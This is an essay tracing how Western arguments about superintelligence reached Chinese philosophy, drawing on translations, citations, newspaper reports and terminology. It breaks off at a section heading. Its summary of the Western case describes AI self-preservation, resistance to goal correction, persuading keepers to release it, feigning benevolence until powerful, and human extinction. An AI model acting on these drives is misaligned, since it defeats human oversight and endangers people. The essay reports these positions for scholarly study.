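# Western sources in Chinese philosophical writing on superintelligence: evidence from texts, citations and translations

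## The question, the Western arguments and the kinds of evidence

Superintelligence (超级智能, one of several rival Chinese terms) means an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly all areas. The best-known Western writers on the subject are Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked on it for many years at Oxford; Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Since about 2015, philosophers in China have also written on it at length. Some warn of catastrophe, including Zhao Tingyang, who fears a self-aware machine. Others, such as Xu Yingjin, are sceptics.

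A Chinese philosopher's argument about the dangers of superintelligence may have originated in one of three ways. It may have come from a Western text, directly or through translations, lectures and newspapers, which is called diffusion. The Chinese and Western authors may both have drawn on a common source, such as a film or a passage in Hume. Or the Chinese author may have worked out the argument alone, which is called independent origin. The origin affects how much weight to give the agreement between Chinese and Western philosophers. If they reached the same warning separately, each group lends the other some support, but if one group took it from the other, there is only one argument to weigh.

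The historian of political thought Quentin Skinner argued that a claim of influence must show that the later author knew the earlier works, could not have found the ideas anywhere else, and could not have developed them alone. Skinner admitted that the last condition is hard to meet. For superintelligence it seems almost impossible to meet, because the basic fear is old and the reasoning behind it is short. Comparing single premises is more manageable than comparing whole books, since an author may borrow one step of an argument and develop the next independently.

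### Six premises

The Western case for catastrophe comes down to six premises.

1. Accelerating progress: technology improves at a growing rate, so machines as intelligent as people will arrive sooner than most people expect.
2. Intelligence explosion: a machine that can design machines will improve itself, and its intelligence may then rise very fast.
3. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
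4. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.
5. Difficulty of control: people will find it hard to restrain or correct such a machine once it exists.
6. Possible extinction: the machine may destroy humanity in the course of pursuing its goal.

The six arguments come from more than one author. The first is from Kurzweil (2001), who did not mean it as a warning. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Much of his evidence came from computers, whose speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every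 two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected people to merge with their machines and the resulting civilization to remain human.

Writers can warn about superintelligence without relying on Kurzweil's exponential curve. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI is mainly a software problem that requires new insight, not just faster chips. A Chinese text that bases its warning on exponential curves therefore probably took them from Kurzweil or his popularisers, whatever its author concludes.

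The intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from the observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses people in every such activity will therefore design better machines than people can, and those will design better ones still. Good was hopeful too, and thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Bostrom added an estimate of speed. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of 2003, thought the last stretch from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the reasoning into a simple ratio, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*,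 explains in a review:

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and growth accelerates unless the difficulty rises as fast. Several Western critics disputed this step. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who held that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world does. Katja Grace, a researcher, found little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might stop machines at the same limit that stops people. Chinese writers who are sceptical of superintelligence can draw on critics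 like these, as pessimists can draw on Bostrom.

The main text for orthogonality and instrumental convergence is a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argued that such skill can serve any goal. He asked readers to imagine a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimals of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. The argument relies heavily on the narrow definition. A philosopher who holds that a truly intelligent being must also understand what is good will want to reject it. Bostrom replied that a machine might lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires and still plan superbly. He also noted a parallel in Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so a Chinese philosopher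 who has read Hume could reach orthogonality without reading Bostrom.

Instrumental convergence concerns the means the machine would seek. Bostrom listed five: self-preservation, keeping its final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it sets no value on survival itself. Even with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, a machine could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom also noted that the reasons for unlimited expansion become harder to predict where several powerful agents compete.

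On control, Bostrom had already argued in the 2003 paper that a superintelligence locked in an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it, and that it would resist attempts to change its top goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe system might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending. In *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) granted that Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that a superintelligence which formed the goal of exterminating people would be almost impossible to stop. But Agar argued that they offer no support for the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce a machine with such a goal. This distinction is also useful for reading Chinese texts, where an author may accept that a superintelligence would be hard to control but deny that the need to control one will ever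 arise.

In the Western argument, a superintelligent machine would cause human extinction out of indifference, because people are made of usable matter, consume energy and might interfere. Bostrom wrote that a machine would immediately turn against humanity if it expected to calculate more decimals of pi by destroying humanity than by cooperating with it. Yudkowsky and colleagues expressly distinguish this from the robot rebellion of science fiction, in which machines resent their low status. Western authors disagree about how likely extinction is. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they hold that loss of control is the default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A reviewer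 for Lawfare judged their thesis unproven, arguing that it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

None of the six premises requires a conscious machine. Bostrom wrote in 2003 of the inner life of an artificial intellect "if it has one", and in 2012 he avoided Omohundro's term "drive" because it suggests a felt tug. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say their best guess is that superintelligence does not need subjective experience, though the book's argument does not rest on this guess. They do think a superintelligence would have to be extremely good at modelling itself, meaning reasoning about its own computations and improving them, but they see human-style self-awareness as only one way of doing that. So a Chinese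 author who makes self-consciousness a condition of danger adds a new premise if the term means felt experience, but not if it means the practical ability to inspect and rewrite oneself, which is already part of the intelligence explosion.

### Ranking the evidence

An explicit citation is the strongest evidence that an author knew a particular text. The next strongest is a marker, which is a detail that points to one source, such as an unusual example or a spelling of a name. A shared order of premises is weaker, and a shared theme is the weakest.

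A good marker of borrowing is an arbitrary detail. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require an example about Boracay, so a Chinese text that mentions the island's sand almost certainly took the example from Bostrom. The same goes for his remark that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, an illustration he took from Yudkowsky. A vivid example is weak evidence if it is widely used. Kurzweil explains exponential growth with the grains of rice on a chessboard, but many other writers tell that story, whereas the figure of 20,000 years is his own. Small details are also stronger evidence when several appear together. Darwin wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Modus Darwin and the real modus darvinii*, that trifling characters help to classify species mainly when they occur with several others.

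The order of a Chinese text's arguments can be evidence of its source because the Western texts order theirs differently. Yudkowsky and colleagues begin with the competition for resources and the threat of extinction, then turn to the intelligence explosion. Bostrom's book starts with the explosion, moves on to the machine's goals, argues for doom, and spends most of its later chapters on control. A Chinese text that closely follows one of these sequences should be examined further. But a writer might independently choose to explain how the machine arises before explaining what it would do, so order alone should not settle the question.

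Shared themes can mislead, because the fear of disobedient machines was common long before Bostrom. An article in the newsletter of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), noted that many science fiction stories describe it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), lists thinking machines on screen from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Her* (2013). Shared words can also mislead. Quentin Skinner, in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), warned against crediting a writer with a view because of "some chance similarity of terminology".

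### Footnotes, present and missing

A missing footnote does not prove that an author reached an idea independently, since essays and newspaper columns often carry no notes. Many Chinese philosophers also read English, attend lectures by foreign visitors and watch American films, so the date of a Chinese translation cannot establish when an author first met an idea. The relevant date is the exposure date, the earliest date at which one can show that the author had access to the source in any language. The influence of a film can also be hard to separate from that of a philosophical argument. Good was a consultant on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so someone who took the idea of an uncontrollable computer from that film may also have absorbed some of his ideas.

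A citation does not prove influence. Authors cite works for support, but also to attack them, fill in background or illustrate a point they already held. Agar, for example, cites Bostrom throughout his article to disagree with him. Some citations are also second-hand. Agar quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else, and cites a book by the journalist James Barrat as his source. Less careful writers leave out the intermediate source. Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine would be especially easy to cite without reading the original, because Vernor Vinge reprinted it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Floridi quotes it at length, and Scientific American's article on Bostrom's ideas, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, prints it again. A Chinese author who cites "Good 1965" may have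 read one of these instead.

### An example with invented numbers

In a passage of *Verbal Behavior* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted in 2025, the psychologist B. F. Skinner says that proof of borrowing has two requirements. The author could have read the earlier work, and the similar passage "is not probable for other reasons". Probability theory lets us quantify the second requirement. The odds of borrowing after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of the chance of seeing that evidence if the author borrowed to the chance of seeing it if the author did not.

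Suppose a Chinese essay warns of superintelligence and, before reading it closely, we put the chance that it borrows from Western writing at 50%. The figures in this table are invented.

| Evidence in the essay | Chance if borrowed | Chance if not borrowed | Ratio | Probability of borrowing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme: "machines may rule us" | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| The paperclip maximiser appears | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 99% |
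| The paperclip maximiser does not appear | 80% | 99.8% | 0.80 | 44% |

The theme raises the probability of borrowing only from 50 to 53 per cent, because almost anyone who writes on the subject will mention it, borrower or not. The paperclip example raises it to 99 per cent because, although on these figures only one borrower in five would use it, practically nobody would invent it again independently. For a reader who started at 10 per cent, the theme would raise the probability to 11 per cent and the paperclip example would raise it to 92 per cent.

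The bottom row shows why a text's failure to mention paperclips is weak evidence against borrowing. Most borrowers would not mention them either, so the omission lowers the probability of borrowing only to 44 per cent. The same reasoning applies to a missing footnote, which is weaker evidence the more often texts of that kind omit their sources.

"Borrowed" here means that the idea came from Western writing by any route. The paperclip example is now so famous that one cannot tell from it whether an author read Bostrom or a newspaper. One also cannot simply multiply the ratios for paperclips, sand grains and decimals of pi, because Bostrom put all three in one sentence and a reader who met one probably met the others.

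### Four verdicts

Each comparison of a Chinese premise with the Western six has one of four outcomes. *Cited reuse* means that the author names a Western source and keeps the substance of the premise. *Changed reuse* means that the author names the source but alters the premise, drops a step or adds one. An *uncited match* means that the premise agrees with an earlier Western one that the author does not name. The author may have borrowed it or reached it independently, and markers and order indicate how likely each explanation is. *No Western match found* means that the search turned up nothing comparable.

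Each premise gets its own verdict, so one essay can receive several. An author who names Bostrom only to refute him has not reused his premise, and the objection must then be compared separately with those of Hanson, Agar, Floridi and the other Western critics. *No Western match found* means only that the search found none, and a lecture or magazine column that it missed could overturn the verdict.

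## When the Western works became available in Chinese

Translation dates show which Western texts a philosopher who reads only Chinese could have used at a given time. Such a philosopher could not have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, until it was translated. Others could read the English original, and Western ideas about superintelligence also reached China through websites, newspapers and conferences.

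### The books

Eight books matter most. Kurzweil wrote two of them and Bostrom one. Another is *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, the journalist from whom Agar took his Yudkowsky quotation. The other four are one each by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London.

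The middle column of the table lists the date usually given for each Chinese edition. These dates are provisional unless the last column confirms them. A newspaper's mention of a Chinese edition shows that the edition existed by that day, but it may already have been on sale for years.

| Work | Usual date of the Chinese edition | What dated press reports confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (《灵魂机器的时代》) | about 2002 | Unconfirmed |
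| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (《奇点临近》) | China Machine Press, about 2011 | Existed by 17 April 2015; publisher and year unconfirmed |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (《超级智能》) | CITIC Press, about early 2015 | Chinese title in use by 16 August 2016; edition unconfirmed |
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | about 2016 | Unconfirmed |
| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* | CITIC Press, 2016 | Confirmed: newly published on 25 May 2016 |
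| Harari, *Homo Deus* (《未来简史》) | 2017 | Chinese title in use by July 2017; edition unconfirmed |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2018 | Unconfirmed |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2020 | Unconfirmed |

The Chinese edition of Shanahan's book is the best documented. In the China Daily article *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time*, Yang (2016) reported that CITIC Press had recently published it and quoted the editor who brought the book to Chinese readers.

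A Chinese translation of *The Singularity Is Near* existed by 17 April 2015, when the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao ran a long article that quoted its cover. The article, *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?") by Liu Liyuan (2015), begins with the cover line, which gives 2045 as the year when computers overtake people. A science journal reprinted the article later in 2015. It is unclear from the article whether the translation was new or four years old.

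The date of the Chinese translation of Bostrom's book most needs checking, because a difference of a few months determines whether it came before or after the events of 2015. EA Forum dates the English original to 3 July 2014. On 16 August 2016, the World Economic Forum's Chinese website, on its page for the writer Thu-Huong Ha, listed an item about Bill Gates's reading advice that calls the book 《超级智能》. This does not prove that a Chinese edition was on sale, since journalists often translate titles themselves. The same item calls Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* 《算法大师》, but that book's Chinese publisher titled it 《终极算法》.

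### An undated translation of Yudkowsky

A full statement of the extinction argument may have appeared in Chinese before Bostrom's book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts a Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under the title *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* ("Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk") (Yudkowsky, 2006). The file has no translator's name, and its only date, 31 August 2006, is that of the English draft.

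The Chinese header describes the chapter as already published in the collection, which came out in 2008 according to MIRI's list of publications. The header of the Korean version, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, still describes it as forthcoming. So either the Chinese translator updated the header or somebody had already updated the English one, and in both cases the translation was probably made no earlier than 2008. The body of the Chinese text still follows the draft, since it refers readers to another chapter on "pages XXX–YYY".

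The other clue is the institute's name, which the header gives as the Singularity Institute. MIRI used that name until 2013, and it still appears in the *December 2012 Newsletter*. A translator who started after the change would probably have used the new name, but could also have copied the old one from the English draft. The most likely date is therefore between 2008 and 2012, though the evidence for the upper limit is much weaker than for the lower one.

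The translator is unknown. Bostrom is 博斯特罗姆 in the header and 博斯崔曼 further on, and Vernor Vinge is both 文基 and 温基, which suggests that several people translated the text or that nobody edited it. The file also has 折迭 where modern simplified Chinese has 折叠 ("to fold"), a typical error of software that converts traditional characters into simplified ones. An earlier version may therefore have been in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

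It is also unclear whether anyone commissioned the translation. Yudkowsky released the English chapter (2008) under a licence that allowed only unaltered copies, so a translator would normally have needed separate permission. MIRI's hosting of the translation suggests that Yudkowsky or the institute approved of it, but a volunteer may have done the work.

There is also no record of who read the translation. MIRI's list links to the file under the label 官话, a word for spoken Mandarin that Chinese readers would hardly expect on a written text. One of the translation's misspellings could help to trace readers, since a Chinese essay that spells Bostrom's name 博斯崔曼 very probably draws on it.

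Anyone who did read it would have found most of the Western case. Yudkowsky explains the intelligence explosion through the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produced 1.0006 new ones on average. One generation took about a tenth of a second, so two minutes contained 1,200 generations, and

1.0006^1200 ≈ 2

The reaction therefore doubled every two minutes. With a factor of 0.9994, it would have roughly halved in the same time. Yudkowsky argues that self-improving machines have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement, the machine's abilities grow rapidly, even if the researchers who built it had made slow, steady progress.

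The chapter separates intelligence from goals through what Yudkowsky calls the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but this doesn't mean the future will be full of cheesecake, because the machine would also need a motive to bake. On control, Yudkowsky warns that a machine may behave well while its programmers are smarter than it is and cause disaster once they no longer are. A system that has learned to produce smiling human faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles once it is powerful enough, and it would probably defeat any attempt to correct it. The chapter also contains a Chinese version of the sentence about human atoms that Agar quoted from Barrat.

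Two of the six premises are weaker or missing in Yudkowsky's chapter. He does not argue from Kurzweil's curves. Faster hardware worries him because it lets people build an AI that they understand less well. He gives no general list of means that every agent would seek, although he argues that a machine has no reason to change its own goals, just as he would not swallow a pill that made him enjoy killing. The other four premises were available in Chinese in a single free document, possibly several years before Bostrom's book. An essay from before 2015 that mentioned giant cheesecakes or the factor 1.0006 would very likely have drawn on this chapter, directly or indirectly, in English or Chinese.

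Another early website has little in Chinese. *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013), a short online book by MIRI's director at the time, credits French and German translators but no Chinese one. The site has a Chinese section, but its bibliography page, *参考书目* (2013), consists of an apology in Chinese that the content is available only in English, followed by the English list.

### Faster routes in 2015

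On 29 March 2015 Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, hosted a breakfast meeting with Bill Gates and Elon Musk at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a news item from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports their comments on superintelligence. Musk compared AI with nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. Gates took the risk just as seriously and said he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book.

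The recommendation was strong publicity for the book, since it came from one of the best-known businessmen in the world, in front of the head of one of China's largest technology companies. Bostrom's institute at Oxford, FHI, advertised the recommendation too. But China Daily's English report on the same day, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu Zheng, 2015), named the book without explaining anything in it, and attributed to Musk a barely intelligible remark about "mathematical models of the evolution of man". A philosopher who learned of Bostrom from a report like this would still have had to find the book's premises elsewhere.

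Liu Liyuan's article in Wenhui Bao appeared less than three weeks later and mentions neither Bostrom nor his book. Its Western material comes from Kurzweil, Stephen Hawking and Barrat. Liu repeats Barrat's fear that robots able to learn and communicate could become the new rulers, about a year before the date usually given for the Chinese edition of Barrat's book. Liu calls Barrat an AI expert, which suggests that Liu learned of his views second-hand. Films were at least as important a source. The worst danger Liu lists is an AI that turns bad and is driven by consciousness to harm people, as in *The Terminator*.

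Another possible source is *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a two-part essay that the American blogger Tim Urban published in January 2015. It explains the arguments of Kurzweil and Bostrom to a general audience. A Chinese translation reportedly spread widely online that year, but its date, translator and readership are unconfirmed.

Liu's article contains indirect evidence of Urban's influence. Liu writes that progress in 2000 was five times as fast as the twentieth-century average, and that the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. Urban's essay gives both multiples. They restate Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 years, since the twentieth century's progress would have taken only 20 years at the 2000 rate, and a thousand times 20 is 20,000. Later in the article, Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says that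 the step from strong AI to super AI would take two years by some forecasts and thirty at most. Urban's essay also reports a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers about the same two intervals.

So many numbers in one article match Urban's that his essay had quite possibly reached Shanghai by April 2015, though a reader of both Kurzweil's and Bostrom's books could have assembled the same figures. Urban's example of a chimpanzee that can learn what a skyscraper is but can never grasp that people built it could also help identify borrowings from his essay in later Chinese texts. A reader's online notes, Toph's Notes' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, include the passage but wrongly name Yudkowsky as the essay's author. A Chinese writer who relied on such notes could therefore credit Yudkowsky with Urban's words.

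### AlphaGo as a rival cause

Chinese philosophers had another reason to write about superintelligence at this time, whether or not they had read a Western book about it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. An online version defeated leading Chinese and Korean players in January 2017, and in May AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Wuzhen. Go comes from China and had long seemed too complex for computers.

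These dates come from Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2017), which printed them with a lecture by Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. The lecture shows how someone could write such a text without drawing on Bostrom. Wei starts from AlphaGo and other recent successes and asks whether the judgement day in *The Terminator* is now near. Wei thought that AI was still far from human intelligence. Go suits a computer because the board is regular, the rules are clear and many recorded games exist, and few other problems meet all these conditions. A newspaper reader who had seen the film could have asked the same question, and a computer scientist could answer it from professional knowledge.

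But AlphaGo cannot have started the Chinese discussion, because the Boao breakfast and Liu Liyuan's article both came about a year before the match against Lee. In September 2015 the World Economic Forum also held a session in Dalian, *What If: Machines Outsmart Us All?* (2015), with interpretation into Mandarin. Shanahan's Chinese edition was probably under way before the match too, since a publisher would struggle to acquire, translate and print a book in the ten weeks between Lee's defeat and Yang's report. The victory may have helped to sell the book. Yang described the edition as well timed because the Chinese technology industry was already debating such ideas, then discussed AlphaGo. Yang's report also mentions the film *Ex Machina*, whose director came across an earlier book by Shanahan while preparing it. Shanahan himself said human-level AI was still a long way off. He rejected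 Kurzweil's precise date for the singularity but expected it to come eventually.

Even so, Kurzweil's date was popular in China. In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee, the Boao Forum for Asia held a televised debate on whether AI would be smarter than humans by 2045. Four of the six panellists thought it would defeat human intelligence before then, according to the forum's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A year later the forum held a round table titled *2045 请回答* (2017) ("2045, please reply"), whose participants thought AI unlikely to acquire self-awareness or feelings. AlphaGo's win may explain why so many people wanted to discuss the subject in 2016, but the choice of 2045 almost certainly goes back to Kurzweil.

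Harari's reception also combined the two causes. He lectured in Beijing on 6 July 2017, about six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, and predicted that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic humans. At Wenhui Bao's event in Shanghai two days later, an engineer in the audience asked about this prediction. Yu Hai, a speaker at the event, agreed with Harari that machines so far have intelligence without consciousness, but said they could end humanity only if they were conscious. Yu thus made consciousness a condition of the danger, which none of the six Western premises does.

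Another speaker, Lin Longnian, said that a conscious robot would do its utmost to survive if people gave it the survival of its body as a goal. This resembles instrumental convergence but lacks the decisive step, because Bostrom's machine would try to survive even if nobody gave it that goal. If Lin's remark had appeared in an essay, a reader who noticed only the theme of self-preservation could easily have mistaken it for Bostrom's premise.

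A text's date alone is weak evidence of whether AlphaGo or the translations prompted it. An author writing in 2016 or 2017 might have been responding to the match, to a book, or to a book that the match had made them interested in. In the earlier odds calculation, the year of publication has a ratio close to one. AlphaGo can explain a sudden interest in the subject and arguments about Go, creativity and calculation, but not a mention of sand grains on Boracay. Essays written between spring 2015 and March 2016 are especially useful because Bostrom's book was already being discussed in China and AlphaGo had not yet beaten Lee.

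### What a translation date can bound

Suppose a Chinese essay from December 2014 argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a worthless goal. If CITIC Press published *Superintelligence* in early 2015, the author did not use the published translation. He or she could still have read the English edition, published that July, or Bostrom's 2012 article. The author could also have found the same point, without reading English, in the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter, if it existed by then. The translation date therefore rules out one edition as the source, but it doesn't make borrowing from the West less likely unless the author read only Chinese and had no other route to the idea.

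The date of a 2017 essay rules out almost nothing on the list as a source except the Chinese editions of Tegmark's and Russell's books. It also doesn't show that the author read any of the books then on sale. Evidence of that has to come from a citation or from the essay's wording. If the essay repeats an unusual phrase chosen by the CITIC translator, the author probably used that edition, and can't have taken the phrase from it before it was published.

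Publication delays make the comparison even less certain. A journal may print an article many months after it was finished, so an essay that appeared shortly after a translation may have been written before it. Newspapers publish within days, so their dates are more informative. Earlier warnings by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis reached Chinese readers separately, and by the 2020s some Chinese philosophers were citing English works directly, so translation dates are most useful for the years around 2015.

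## How the Chinese vocabulary was formed

Chinese usually translates the parts of a foreign technical term and seldom copies its sound. Linguists call the result a loan translation. The word for artificial intelligence, 人工智能 (réngōng zhìnéng), consists of 人工, "man-made", and 智能, "intelligence". The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), traces it to a paper that Li Jiazhi and three co-authors presented to the Chinese Association of Automation in 1978 and published in 1979. There may be an earlier use, but the word was almost certainly a translation from the start, because the paper surveyed foreign research.

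The words for superintelligence arose in the same way, except that nobody settled on a standard. Translators, bloggers and academics coined their own equivalents, and most of the English terms now have several. A rare choice of word can help trace sources by showing which translation an author read. The variety also makes arguments harder to compare, since some of the Chinese words have connotations that the English ones lack.

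The table lists the earliest uses found, but the words may well be older. The entry "about 2008–2012" refers to the undated Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter.

| English term | Chinese term | Literal sense | Earliest use found | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 奇点 (qídiǎn) | strange point | about 2008–2012, in an institute's name | 技术奇点 (jìshù qídiǎn), "technological singularity" |
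| Superintelligence | 超级智能 (chāojí zhìnéng) | super intelligence | about 2008–2012, in a book title | 超智能 (chāo zhìnéng), 超级智慧 (chāojí zhìhuì), 超人工智能 (chāo réngōng zhìnéng) |
| Intelligence explosion | 智力爆炸 (zhìlì bàozhà) | explosion of intellect | about 2008–2012 | 智能爆炸 (zhìnéng bàozhà) |
| Existential risk | 生存危机 (shēngcún wēijī) | survival crisis | about 2008–2012 | 生存风险 (shēngcún fēngxiǎn), 存在风险 (cúnzài fēngxiǎn) |
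| General AI | 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng) | general-purpose AI | about 2008–2012 | 强人工智能, in popular usage |
| Strong AI | 强人工智能 (qiáng réngōng zhìnéng) | strong AI | June 2015 | 完全人工智能 (wánquán réngōng zhìnéng), "full AI" |
| Alignment | 对齐 (duìqí) | lining up | 2024 | 友好 (yǒuhǎo), "friendly", in older texts |

### Singularity

Chinese mathematicians and physicists used 奇点 long before anyone applied it to machines. In mathematics it means a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, and in physics it can mean the centre of a black hole. Vinge and Kurzweil borrowed the English term, "singularity", so Chinese translators could use the established equivalent. Japanese and Korean translators used a different word. The entry on superintelligence at Weblio, a Japanese dictionary site, has 技術的特異点, and the Korean version of Yudkowsky's chapter has 특이점, which is 特異點 in Chinese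 characters. Unlike many modern Chinese terms, 奇点 apparently did not come through Japanese.

The Chinese word was soon joined by 奇点理论 ("singularity theory"), a term that was easy to criticize. Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, used it as the title of a column against Kurzweil. Wang judged the idea by the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory and found no rigorous mathematics, no testable measure and no repeatable experiment. Part of this criticism depends on the word "theory", because Kurzweil's 2045 date is a forecast, which can come true without being a theory. Singularity theory is also the name of an unrelated field of mathematics.

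### Superintelligence

Several of the rival terms already appear in the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter. The being that might bake an enormous cheesecake is a 超级智慧体, a self-improving system reaches 超智慧 within weeks, and an imaginary computer in a psychology experiment is 超智能. The fourth form, 超级智能, occurs in the title of a book by Bill Hibbard. Both 超 and 超级 mean "super", so choosing between them makes little difference to the meaning. The choice between 智能 and 智慧 matters more, because Chinese speakers know 智能 from 智能手机, "smartphone", whereas 智慧 ordinarily means wisdom.

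This difference affects how readers understand the orthogonality thesis. In English, the idea that a superintelligence might care only about paperclips is startling but not contradictory. If the word is 超级智慧, the idea becomes that a supremely wise being might care only about paperclips, which many readers would call impossible because wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting. The translation then introduces part of the moral objection to the thesis, so whether such an objection is a reply to Bostrom may depend on which Chinese word its author had in mind.

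The term 超人工智能, "super artificial intelligence", spread with Tim Urban's essay. According to Wang, a Chinese translation appeared in February 2015, a month after the original, and circulated widely on the messaging service WeChat. In a post written after AlphaGo's victory, a user of the Chinese forum V2EX credited the translation to 谢熊猫君, a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and said they had first read it a year earlier. The February date makes it more likely that Liu Liyuan took figures from Urban for the Wenhui Bao article that April.

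Wang listed 超人工智能 among the essay's sensational expressions, along with "travel through space and time". A more serious drawback is that the term narrows the idea, since a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense need not be a machine. Wang's own wording does the same to a quotation from Vinge. Vinge predicted "superhuman intelligence" within thirty years and thought that enhanced human beings might achieve it, but in Wang's Chinese he predicts 超级人工智能, which only a machine could be.

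Philosophers have since tended to use 超级智能. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University and Zhou Ying of Shanghai Jiao Tong University use it in the title of their 2024 article, *超级智能：进路及其应对* ("Superintelligence: approach and response"). Wu Jing and Dong Yize (2026) examine the word in *超级智能是AI领域的新“话术”吗* ("Is superintelligence just another buzzword in AI?"). A 话术 (huàshù) is a script of the kind that salespeople learn. Wu and Dong argue that the industry uses a vaguely defined term to attract resources and influence public debate, a criticism that would apply equally to the English word.

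### Intelligence explosion

The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter translates Good's "intelligence explosion" as 智力爆炸. This was an unlucky choice, because 智力 is the word in 智力测试, "intelligence test", and Yudkowsky spends a whole section warning readers against that association. He argues that people who hear "intelligence" think of Einstein or a chess player, when they should think of whatever enabled humans, and no other species, to reach the moon. The translators were also inconsistent, using 智慧 and 智力 in two neighbouring sentences about the danger of underestimating intelligence. A Chinese reader could reasonably have taken these for two different things.

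The rival form, 智能爆炸, fits better with 人工智能. It appears, followed by the English term in brackets, in ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to ASI"), a discussion note based on research at DeepMind, but the word must be much older than the note. The note describes a single, instantaneous "intelligence explosion singularity" as unlikely, a phrase that combines Good's idea with Vinge's and Kurzweil's. A Chinese text that mentions 奇点 may therefore rely on accelerating progress, on self-improvement or on both, and readers have to work out which from the author's reasoning.

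The word "explosion" is a poor marker. Chinese also has 人口爆炸, "population explosion", so an author could have come up with the metaphor alone.

### Strong AI and general AI

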